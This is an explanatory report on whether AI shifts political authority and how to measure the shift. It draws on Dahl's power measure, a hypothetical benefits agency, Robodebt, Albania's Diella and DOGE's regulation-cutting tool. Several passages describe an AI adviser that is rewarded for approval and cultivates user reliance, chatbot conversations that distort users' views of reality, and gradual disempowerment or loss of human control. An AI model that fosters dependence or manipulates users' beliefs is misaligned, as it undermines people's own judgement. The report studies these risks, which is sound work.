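# Does AI change who holds political authority, and how can the change be measured?

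## What it means for AI to change who holds authority

Political authority is the recognised right to make decisions that other people must follow, such as setting a tax, granting a pension or sending an army abroad. In a democracy, voters give officials that right and can take it back. Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect this arrangement in two ways. It can be used as a tool, for instance to win votes or mislead voters, while the same people and institutions keep making the decisions. Or its spread can change who decides, who can refuse, and whom officials have to listen to.

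### A tool inside the system, or a change to the system

Early writing on the subject treated AI mostly as a tool. In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, written within a year of ChatGPT's release, Kreps and Kriner (2023) worried mainly about the volume of text AI could produce. Elected officials read their mail partly to find out what constituents feel strongly about, and a flood of machine-written letters would make the mail an unreliable guide. Voters would have more trouble finding out what officials had done. Faced with so much dubious material, people might reasonably decide to believe nothing, which would weaken trust in general.

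The usual examples fit this description. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) recounts two. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, robocalls in a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters and urged them to save their vote for November. In March 2022, someone posted a fabricated video (a deepfake) in which Ukraine's President Zelenskyy appeared to call for surrender. The video was crude and did not fool people for long, but the Ukrainian government had to give attention to refuting it in the first weeks of an invasion.

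Many experts expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. After those elections, Jackson and Woolley argued in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) that attention should move to slower risks. In the essay's Spanish edition, *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026), they explain that AI-generated fakes mattered less than people feared because more content adds little to an internet already full of it, and because nobody needs sophisticated technology to persuade people of what they already believe. They worry that officials will use software instead of talking with the public, that wealth and power will concentrate in fewer hands until only the façade of democracy remains, and that a few technology companies will control what people can find out.

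A related argument starts from history. Industrialisation brought workers together in cities, where a strike could stop production, and states came to depend on broad taxes and mass armies. Ordinary people could therefore put pressure on those in power by refusing to cooperate. On this argument, machines that can work, watch and fight might change that balance of power, while deepfakes and fake accounts leave it roughly the same. An essay in Tech Policy Press instead argues that who owns AI, and so has the right to control it, matters more fundamentally for democracy than who spreads false stories.

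A rough way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the same people can still decide, refuse and demand a hearing once everyone has seen through the fake and the campaign is over. After the New Hampshire robocalls they could, since the state had the same voters with the same votes, and the same officials counted them.

The two kinds of change are not always easy to tell apart. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Jackson and Woolley report that about a third came from automated accounts set up by telecommunications companies and another third from a single computer science student. This was the use of a tool, and an old one. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that an overwhelmed agency is likely to respond by filtering what it receives.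 It may use AI to sort the comments, require more complicated forms, or charge for a quicker reply, and each of these determines who gets heard. If the agency keeps the new filter after the number of comments falls, the use of the tool has led to the other kind of change.

### Power, authority, sovereignty and delegation

Power is the ability of one actor to change what another does, or to secure an outcome against resistance. *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the Yale political scientist Dahl, illustrates the first part of this definition with traffic. A policeman who stands in an intersection and sends traffic left has power over drivers who would otherwise have gone straight. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. Dahl expressed the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities. The part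 about resistance comes from the sociologist Max Weber, whose definition appears alongside Dahl's on the website Who Rules America.

Dahl deliberately limited power to relations among people. That restriction is useful here because people who say "the algorithm has power" usually mean that its owners, its designers or the officials who rely on it have power. Jackson and Woolley similarly interpret government by machines as government by whoever owns the machines. The drawback is that if a system that nobody really steers came to decide an outcome, people could lose control over it without anyone else gaining control, and an assessment that looked only for a new ruler would miss the loss.

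Authority is the recognised right to make a decision that others must follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Drivers who accept the authority of whoever set the limit believe they have a duty to obey it, even if they would have picked another number. Authority also covers only some decisions. A manager can tell employees to do one task even when another would be more efficient, but may have no right to order them to do something dangerous.

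An official can lose authority over someone while keeping power over them. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, imagine a policeman who asks to enter a house. The householder lets him in, assuming that he has a good reason. If the householder then learns that he has none but keeps complying out of fear, the policeman has kept his power and lost his authority, although his badge and gun are the same. Bachrach and Baratz call authority the opposite of power, which most people would find too strong, but their example explains why the word "recognised" is in the definition. An observer can study whether people treat an official's right as genuine, and what they do when they stop, while leaving the question of whether it is genuine to moral philosophy.

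Sovereignty is final authority within a political community, the kind that can overrule or recall every other authority there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as "supreme authority within a territory". In many countries, for example, the national parliament could cancel a town council's parking ban, and no other body in the country could force parliament to back down, though voters could replace its members. Ford (1998), in *Sovereignty*, describes an older view that such authority must also be absolute, indivisible and perpetual, "not merely delegated for a time". Ford adds that critics have found all of this hard to reconcile with how real states work. Federations divide final authority, and courts limit it. This report needs only the narrower idea of a final authority that can recall the others.

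Delegation means handing a decision to another person, body or machine while keeping the right to take it back. A flat owner who lets an agent choose the tenants has delegated that choice, because the owner can still end the arrangement. If the owner has lost the contract and no longer knows who lives in the flat, that right may be of little use, and delegation starts to become a loss of authority.

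A hypothetical benefits agency shows how the four terms fit together. Parliament has the last word on who should receive disability payments, subject to the voters. It has delegated individual cases to the agency, whose caseworkers have authority to grant or refuse a claim. The agency then buys an AI system that recommends a decision on each claim. Installing the system changes nobody's authority. But if the caseworkers come to accept whatever it recommends, power shifts to the people who configured it, because they can change what claimants receive even if the law stays the same.

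### Three faces of power

The agency's case suggests looking at individual decisions and seeing who gets their way. Dahl did this in his 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, by comparing what different groups wanted on the city's main issues with what the city did. He found that different groups won on different issues and that no single elite controlled the outcomes.

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, noted that sociologists kept finding that a few people ran a town, while political scientists kept finding that power was widely spread. They thought part of the problem was that people also exercise power by keeping matters off the agenda, which researchers miss if they study only open disputes. Their 1963 article describes school administrators in a small town who had real grievances but kept quiet, knowing that rural values dominated there, that few professionals held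 leading posts and that the town settled everything by unanimous vote. Because the administrators kept quiet, a count of wins and losses would have shown no conflict over the schools.

The political theorist Steven Lukes added a third face of power. The powerful can shape what other people want, sometimes without intending to, so that no grievance forms. This is the hardest of the three to study, because contentment looks the same from outside whether or not somebody produced it. People may also seem content because they have limited their wishes to what seems possible, without anyone encouraging them to, as Jon Elster argued. Or they may be pretending. James Scott, who studied slaves, serfs and other subordinate groups, thought that these groups often saw their situation clearly and acted out consent because it was safer.

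All three could happen at the invented agency. The agency might win a dispute with a claimant over a payment. The system's menu might have no entry for a claimant's condition, so nobody considers the claim. Or claimants might ask a chatbot what they are entitled to, conclude that they deserve nothing, and never apply. Only the dispute would leave a decision in the agency's files. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about a wider version of the chatbot case, in which many people rely on a few similarly trained models and the range of ways to describe a public problem narrows. A slant in millions of private conversations is much harder to notice than a slant in a newspaper, which rivals can see and attack.

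### What makes authority democratic

A government can hold effective and widely accepted authority without being a democracy. Democratic authority must meet further conditions, and four matter most here: voters authorise it, those who use it have to account for what they do, the people it affects can contest particular decisions, and voters can remove the decision-makers.

Authorisation usually means that a decision-maker's power can be traced back to a vote through a chain of appointments and laws. Voters do not elect caseworkers, for example, and in many countries they do not elect judges. Putting a machine somewhere in that chain does not necessarily break it. Silence, however, is a poor substitute for authorisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example in which a window washer swings in on a board meeting and makes a proposal. If no one objects, that hardly counts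 as the board's consent, because the window washer had no standing to make the proposal. The same doubt applies when an official or supplier introduces an AI system and treats the lack of complaints as permission.

Accountability requires officials to explain their actions to somebody who can impose consequences. Individuals can hold officials accountable by contesting their decisions. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, a challenger needs a record of what information the decision-maker relied on, what rule applied, and why that rule fitted the facts. A court can question a caseworker under oath about all of this, but it cannot question a model in the same way. An explanation that a model produces afterwards may not match the process that led to its output.

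Finally, if voters can dismiss a minister but the next minister cannot replace the AI system that makes the decisions, voters have only part of the power of removal they had before.

These conditions can fail separately. The invented agency might answer to an elected minister but give no reasons for its refusals. Or it might offer excellent appeals but depend on a supplier that no government could realistically drop. Political philosophers also disagree about which conditions matter most. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) compares the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick and concludes that none is sufficient alone. It proposes combining Hobbes's accountability, Locke's rights, Rousseau's participation, Rawls's fairness and Nozick's safeguards against coercion. The four conditions used here are less ambitious, but an assessor can check each one using records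 such as statutes, appeal files and contracts.

### The claims at issue

People who think that AI is changing who holds authority make several claims, and one could be true without the others.

One claim is that governments are delegating decisions to machines. This means that officials in some areas have in effect stopped deciding, not only that they use software. Jackson and Woolley expect large language models, the software behind chatbots, to make this existing practice more widespread and less transparent.

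Another claim is that a few companies and states control the chips, computing power and models that everyone else's use of AI depends on. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology firms, has described AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". A concentrated market does not by itself change who holds political authority, so anyone making this claim must also explain how market concentration affects public decisions.

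Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make a more recent claim about model rules, the developer's written standards and contract terms for what an AI model will and will not do. They argue that a government that buys a model also gets the developer's judgements about acceptable conduct, and that this is a problem even when the model works as intended. Those rules would bind the state even though no legislature had passed them.

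The last is about citizen leverage, meaning what citizens can withhold that rulers need, such as work, taxes, military service and obedience. If AI can supply enough of these, rulers may have less reason to listen to citizens, even in a country that still holds elections. Writers use the term "gradual disempowerment" when humans lose influence in small steps like this, without any seizure of power.

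Some people expect AI to spread power instead. Kreps and Kriner noted in 2023 that a chatbot could guide someone through a complicated bureaucracy or help draft a letter to a representative, assistance that well-connected people have always had. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, could let a country or a group of countries run and adapt its own systems. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that this is possible and that easier coordination might make new democratic institutions practical. This optimistic view is as testable as the others. If it is right, more people should be contesting decisions successfully, and governments should be finding it easier to change suppliers. Both views could also be right in different places. For example, claimants could gain power over a benefits office while the office loses power to its supplier.

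An assessment can take these questions in the following order:

1. Fix the actors, the decision and the baseline for comparison.
2. Trace how far officials have handed the decision to a machine.
3. Count who can decide, and find out who sets the options.
4. Measure how concentrated control over AI is.
5. Test whose rules govern the AI that the state uses.
6. Measure how far rulers still depend on citizens.
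7. Estimate the risk that a small group seizes power.
8. Check whether the public and its representatives can take authority back.
9. Combine the results into an index or a profile.

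## Fixing the actors, the decision and the baseline

"AI threatens democracy" is difficult to test, because people can fit almost any news about AI to it. An assessor needs a claim that names who has gained power, over whom, on which decisions, since when, and compared with what. For example, "Since 2024 the benefits agency's software supplier has gained power over which disability claims caseworkers refuse, compared with the same caseworkers deciding without the software." This claim might be false, and an assessor could find out whether it is.

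### Dahl's measure of power

Dahl made a similar complaint about the statement that the President has power over Congress, which he thought was not empty but not very useful either. He wanted to know four more things. The base of an actor's power is the resources it can draw on, such as the President's veto. The means are what it does with them, for instance threatening to use the veto. The scope is the set of responses it can affect, such as whether Congress passes a bill. The amount is how much difference the means make to the chance of a response. Political scientists now usually add the domain, meaning the people over whom the actor has power. (Dahl used "domain" as another word for the base, and counted the people separately.)

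The amount is a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something when A intervenes, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does not. A's power over B, for that act and that intervention, is

M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher suggests it and the chance stays at 1 in 100, the suggestion has no power. If the teacher threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, the threat has power 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the boy, who would otherwise have stayed at home, goes swimming. M does not depend on what A intended, which makes it suitable for AI, where a supplier can unintentionally change thousands of decisions with a software update.

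Dahl also warned about a problem he called the chameleon. He and two colleagues had ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions followed their votes. A senator who guessed what the majority would do and voted the same way would have ranked near the top without influencing anybody. Similarly, an AI system trained on an agency's past decisions will match the caseworkers' decisions most of the time because it imitates them, so the agreement is evidence of their influence on the system.

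Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl's 1957 concept of power covers all three faces of power, including agenda control and the shaping of people's wishes, and that even Lukes accepts this. Critics often say Dahl's approach misses those two, but Baldwin replies that they were attacking the way Dahl studied New Haven. In practice, the assessor has to choose the act carefully. At the benefits agency, the act could be a caseworker refusing a claim, but to detect the effect of a chatbot that discourages people from applying, it would have to be a claimant submitting a claim.

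The results cannot be added into a single total. Dahl could get ten students to an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying their parking time. He thought no one could say who had more power without being willing to treat students and drivers as comparable. An assessor with one figure for a benefits agency and another for a court has the same difficulty.

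### The benefits agency in numbers

The invented agency from the previous section decides 100,000 claims a year, and its AI system recommends refusing 20,000 of them. Caseworkers refuse 98% of those claims when they see the recommendation and would refuse 88% if they did not. So p₁ is 0.98, p₂ is 0.88, and the advice has power 0.10. The agency refuses 19,600 of these claims with the advice and would refuse 17,600 without it, so the advice causes 2,000 more refusals a year.

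The 98% agreement rate doesn't show that the machine decides these claims, because caseworkers would have refused most of them anyway. Even 0.10 means that 2,000 people go without a payment they would otherwise have received. We can't tell from either figure whether those people were entitled to the money. The system might be catching bad claims that tired caseworkers miss, or it might be wrong about all 2,000.

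The average can also hide differences between claimants. The advice might have no effect on most cases but settle nearly every case for people with one rare condition. The calculation also covers only the files that the system recommends refusing. Its advice to grant the other 80,000 may change decisions too, and the agency would need another pair of numbers to find out.

"The advice has power 0.10" is shorthand for somebody's power over the caseworkers. The figure comes from comparing decisions made when caseworkers see the advice with decisions made when they don't, so it belongs most directly to whoever chooses to show them the advice, probably the agency's managers. To measure the supplier's power, an assessor would instead compare decisions under the supplier's present settings with decisions under other settings it could have chosen. If the managers set the threshold for refusal themselves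 and can change it whenever they like, the supplier may have little power even though the advice has a lot.

### Why the second number needs a trial

The agency can calculate the 98% from its own records. The 88% is harder to estimate because it concerns what caseworkers would have done with the same files in a situation that did not occur. Refusal rates from the year before the system was introduced are a poor substitute, since the law, the staff and the applicants may all have changed. Files that the system recommends granting are also a poor comparison, because they are presumably stronger claims.

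A randomised trial solves this. The system scores every file, but the software shows caseworkers the recommendation for only a random selection of files. Researchers then take all the files that the system recommended refusing and compare the refusal rate where caseworkers saw the recommendation with the rate where they did not. Because the selection was random, the claims in the two groups should be alike on average.

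Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signature or must first deposit money as cash bail. A fixed formula recommends one or the other, using a risk score based on age and criminal history. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 52% of cases (173 of 335) with the recommendation in view and 43% (149 of 344) without it, a power of about 0.08. When the formula recommended release on a signature, the judge agreed in 89% of cases with the recommendation in view and 85% without it, a power of about 0.03.

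Across all cases, the judge agreed with the formula 75.5% of the time after seeing its recommendation and 69.9% without seeing it, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study with a similarly modest result, in which people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The Dane County trial used a formula far simpler than current AI, so its 0.08 can't be used to predict the effect of a modern system in a benefits office. The trial also had so few cases that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.16. With 1,000 flagged files in each group, about five weeks' worth, the invented agency could estimate its 0.10 to within roughly 0.02.

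The advice in Dane County had some power, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it did not significantly improve the judge's ability to predict who would miss court or commit a new crime.

Trials like this can still mislead. The Dane County judge saw the score only on even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that this design assumes that advice on one file has no effect on the next. But a judge who wants to be consistent may ignore a score that appears only half the time, or may learn its pattern and apply it to the cases where it is missing. Either habit would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of using the system on every case. Economists often deal with this problem by randomising at two levels. The agency could do the same by randomly assigning caseworkers to get the advice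 on every file, on half or on none.

Fear of managers could distort the result even more. Baldwin recounts that Dahl later changed his definition, partly to deal with what Carl Friedrich had called "the rule of anticipated reactions", the tendency of people to do what the powerful want before being told. Suppose the agency's managers question every caseworker who disagrees with the system. Caseworkers will try to guess its recommendation even where the trial hides it, so both refusal rates will be near 98%. The measured power will then fall towards zero in the very cases where the real power is greatest. The group without advice needs a promise that nobody will compare their decisions with the system's recommendations.

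If an agency won't run a trial, researchers can compare claims that scored just above and just below the threshold for recommending refusal, or offices that received the system early with offices that received it late. Both methods are weaker than a trial because they depend on assumptions that a trial doesn't need.

### Heavy use of AI is not the same as losing power

Many proposed measures of disempowerment count how much people use AI without fixing the actors, the decision or the baseline. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post from the AI safety community, objects that such counts cannot separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost any power that matters, and many will be glad of the help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Kulveit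 and colleagues, who worry about gradual disempowerment, list distinguishing helpful augmentation from the displacement of human influence among their research priorities.

Evidence from individual users supports the objection. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Deferring to an AI or losing a skill is not enough. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go. They applied this definition to 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. The most common severe problem was the potential to seriously distort the user's view of reality, which they found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. A measure of adoption would have counted all 1.5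 million. The researchers could usually identify only the potential for harm, because they could not observe what users did afterwards, and they studied private life rather than public authority.

Dahl's measure avoids the worst of this mistake. If the agency used AI to draft every letter and no decision changed, the AI's power over decisions would be zero. But the objection still partly applies, because a caseworker who reads the advice, notices an overlooked medical report and changes her mind for good reasons adds to M just as much as one who clicks "accept" without reading. A positive M therefore shows that the advice changes decisions, but we need more evidence to tell whether the caseworkers have lost anything.

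The post suggests that people may be losing power if they cannot predict what a system will do, report feeling disempowered, or approve its decisions without checking. A tester can detect unchecked approval by sending people bad recommendations that they ought to catch. Self-reports seem the weakest of these signs, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Testing with bad recommendations is more convincing, although a reply to the post notes that it mostly catches failures somebody expected. It also misses overseers who spot an error but keep quiet because they fear being liable for it.

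### Losing control without anyone gaining it

Dahl's measure concerns two actors, but one can lose control without the other gaining it, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. People can lose that ability because AI disrupts what they are doing, even if no AI system gains control. In one of the paper's examples, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence becomes worse at establishing facts, while the people who send the fakes may want quite different things and gain little from the confusion.

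The same could happen at the agency. Suppose a new minister tells it to be more generous to people whose illness comes and goes. Caseworkers would once have carried out the instruction within weeks. Now they follow a system trained on old decisions. Nobody on the staff knows how to change its handling of such claims, and the supplier cannot do it reliably either. The instruction no longer changes what claimants receive, so by Dahl's measure the minister has lost power, and nobody else has gained it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this possibility on a much larger scale, with formal authority persisting after effective influence has disappeared.

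It therefore makes sense to calculate M for the suspected gainers and also for the people who are supposed to have power, here the minister, Parliament and the claimants. The figures need not add up to a constant, and several actors could gain together. If the software clears a backlog, for example, the minister gets policies carried out sooner and claimants get to an appeal sooner.

Chin and colleagues add that whether humans have control depends on which humans and which level of decision one means. Caseworkers may lose control of individual files while Parliament keeps control of who is eligible, so simply saying that humans have lost control would be misleading.

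### How much of this is new?

Another objection is that people handed their decisions to impersonal systems long before AI. The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that modern states and corporations are already artificial decision-makers, built by people and able to outlive and overrule the individuals inside them. A claimant who was refused in 1985 had no part in writing the forms and rules she faced, and probably never met the person who applied them. Chin and colleagues likewise think that losing control, in their sense, has long been possible.

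The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a different kind of continuity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but did not act like a separate species. Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that AI has its effects when people deploy it, and that a new capability must pass through a long chain of products, habits, laws and organisations before it changes society. They expect that chain to slow the effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative, expect the speed of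 human and organisational change to limit its pace, and say that institutions need serious reform.

Critics doubt that the comparison with earlier technologies will last. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and warns that superintelligent AI would bring far larger changes. The writer Scott Alexander sees the crux as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design cannot by itself remove obstacles outside the system, such as a law or an unwilling organisation. However, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) limits the framework to the period before any such discontinuity. This disagreement is largely about the future, so someone judging whether authority has already shifted does not need to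 settle it.

Slow adoption has a limited bearing on that judgement. It reduces the number of decisions and people that AI affects, which are the scope and domain of the power, but not the amount of power in an office that already uses the system. A claimant can lose a payment because of an AI system without ever using one, even if AI is still marginal in most people's daily lives, as Lambert (2026) observes in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*. Slow adoption is also not evidence against gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. It matters mainly because it leaves time to notice a change and reverse it.

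### The baseline settles much of the dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing the present with different baselines. Suppose the agency gave caseworkers a printed checklist before it bought the AI system, and with the checklist they refused 95% of the kind of claims the system now flags. After five years with the system, the agency hides its advice again, and the caseworkers, who have learned its patterns, refuse 93%. The table compares the 98% refusal rate with the system to each alternative. All the figures are invented.

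| Compared with | Refusal rate without the AI's advice | Power of the advice | Refusals a year that turn on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers deciding unaided | 88% | 0.10 | 2,000 |
| Caseworkers using the old checklist | 95% | 0.03 | 600 |
| Caseworkers after five years, with the advice hidden | 93% | 0.05 | 1,000 |

The size of the shift depends on the baseline, even when the subtraction is done correctly. Someone who thinks AI continues what bureaucracies always did will naturally compare it with the paper checklist and find that most of the shift happened before AI. Someone who worries about human judgement will compare it with the unaided caseworker and find a shift more than three times as large.

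The checklist comparison leaves out who controls the criteria. Officials who answered to the minister wrote the checklist, claimants could read it, and a court could strike out an item. If a supplier now sets the criteria that count against a claim and nobody outside the company can inspect them, power has moved to a different actor. The continuity objection would miss this change even if it is right that the amount of impersonal power has hardly changed.

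The five-year comparison has a different weakness. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines an adviser's power much as Dahl would, as how far it can move events from what the person would have done unadvised. In Oberman's model, reliance grows as the adviser cultivates it and fades when the adviser stops. For example, a driver asks for directions, finds them reliable, stops checking them, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. Oberman acknowledges that the model keeps the driver's original competence as the baseline, although real people's unaided skills decline. An assessor who instead uses today's caseworkers as the baseline will find that the power of the advice has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, even though the advice now also influences the decisions they make without it.

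Comparing each year only with the year before would hide even more, since a shift of 0.01 a year is easy to miss but adds up to 0.10 over a decade. A single early trial could also be misleading. In one of Oberman's worked examples, an adviser rewarded for approval has an incentive to build up reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen.

The agency would do best to fix a starting date, repeat the trial every few years, and report how the results compare with both the unaided caseworker and whatever the AI replaced. It needs to collect those baselines before it introduces the system, or very soon afterwards, because ten years later few of its caseworkers will ever have decided a claim on their own.

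## Tracing how far a public decision has been handed to a machine

A randomised trial can show that the benefits agency's software changes decisions. It can't show which people in the agency still decide anything, because several of them stand between the law and a refusal letter, and the software may have replaced some of them and merely informed others. To find out, an assessor can pick one kind of decision and follow it from the statute to the appeal, asking these questions in order:

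1. Who holds the legal power to decide? The statute or a written delegation usually names an office.
2. Who chose the system's aims and thresholds? The contract, the settings and the minutes of meetings should identify a minister, a manager or the supplier.
3. What data enters the system, and who can correct it?
4. Who sees the recommendation, and do they also see the reasons for it and the full file?
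5. Who signs the decision?
6. How long do they have for each case?
7. Who hears appeals, and what can that body examine and change?

The early answers limit what people later in the process can do. For example, some US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary program, to predict reoffending. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* reports that researchers in Germany found it favours jail over bail for people awaiting trial, because it prioritises preventing new offences over avoiding needless detention. Even a judge who has plenty of time and reads the score carefully is working with a trade-off that somebody else chose.

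### What a signature shows

A signature shows who is legally responsible for a decision, but not whether that person weighed the case. That depends on how much time they had, what was on the screen, and what happens to them if they disagree with the machine.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) documents an extreme example at an American health insurer. Software picked out claims where the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, but if the average time is right, the doctors decided almost none of the refusals they signed.

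An assessor can often estimate the time per case from a staffing budget. Suppose an agency's system recommends refusing 20,000 claims a year. If it takes half an hour to read a file properly, the agency needs 10,000 hours of work, or about six full-time caseworkers. If the budget pays for only one, she has about five minutes per file. The design of the form also matters, because a busy caseworker will agree with the system more often when agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation and a manager's approval.

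A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. A parliament that sets pensions by formula has made a human decision about millions of people at once, and nobody needs to sign each payment. The meaning of a missing signature depends on whether someone with the legal power chose the formula and whether the law allowed it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved no AI, failed on the second count. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to reclaim welfare payments it believed people had wrongly received. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals, so a computer divided each total by 26 and compared the result with the person's reported earnings. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, lost their job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight,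 including those when they had truthfully reported no earnings.

The Secretary of the social services department held the legal power to raise a debt, while ministers and senior officials chose the aim of saving money. The law required fortnightly income figures, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging annual income did not fit the law. Officers had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, often by contacting employers. At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, and people who could not produce old payslips were left with the averaged figure. For most debts, then, no officer saw a recommendation, signed it or spent any time considering the case.

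Appeals helped only the people who brought them. From early 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and each decision bound the department only in that case. The department did not appeal the rulings, and it kept using averaging until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. Justice Murphy of that court approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

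The computer produced the debts, but ministers and senior officials kept their authority and could have ended the scheme at any time. The officers who used to check the figures lost their part in the decision, and recipients had to disprove a debt instead of the state having to prove it. The scheme went uncorrected for four years even though its formula was not secret and was simple enough to check by hand.

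### Albania's AI minister

Diella is nearly the opposite case, because the government announced a complete handover that did not happen in law. Diella began as a chatbot on Albania's online portal for public services, and in September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister. The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported that it would make all decisions on public tenders. But the president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella (Tirana Times, 2025), so the legal power stayed with a person.

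Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two decrees that concern Diella, the "virtual minister", and on 8 October 2026 the Court refused. It held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to the text printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026). The full reasons followed in November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the Court described Diella as an instrument for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity and no ministry behind it. The constitutional rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions.

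The Court turned the deputies away because they lacked standing and the decrees were not the kind of general rule it can review, so the decrees remain in force. Its statement that software cannot take over public powers concerns only legal authority. Procurement officers could still come to approve whatever a risk score favoured, which would give the software's owners power over tenders without any transfer of authority that a court could see.

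So far there is little sign that this has happened, because the government still describes AI in procurement as a plan. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing in which AI will analyse risk. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government promises that technology will support every step while people continue to make the decisions. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, is due to join Diella soon. Reports conflict on when AI use will begin. The economy minister aims for autumn of next year in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, but the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*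 says it will start within the autumn.

Little is known about the other steps. Lutfi Dervishi, an Albanian political scientist, said in Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* that nobody had explained how Diella works, and warned that a corrupt system could manipulate or filter its data. The source of that data is therefore a more pressing question than Diella's title as minister. The state agency that built Diella is under investigation for rigging tenders, although IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that Diella's development was not one of them. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him drop appeals against the agency's tenders. If they are right, the appeals stage was already compromised before AI was introduced.

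Once the risk analysis starts, it will be worth finding out whether a low score exempts a tender from further checks. If it does, the system will in effect decide which contracts nobody examines.

### AI and federal rules in the United States

American agencies have also used AI to write and cut the rules themselves, which affects many more people than a decision on any single claim. *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* (Natanson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious plan. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office set up by President Trump, built a tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and mark those that no statute required. DOGE staff expected to remove about half of the regulations. At the housing department, the tool had produced decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee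 there said it had marked correct legal wording as a mistake in several places.

*Government by AI?* (Coburn, 2026) reports that officials at the transportation department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations faster. They told staff that a draft could take 20 minutes and that they wanted rules to go from an idea to White House review in 30 days.

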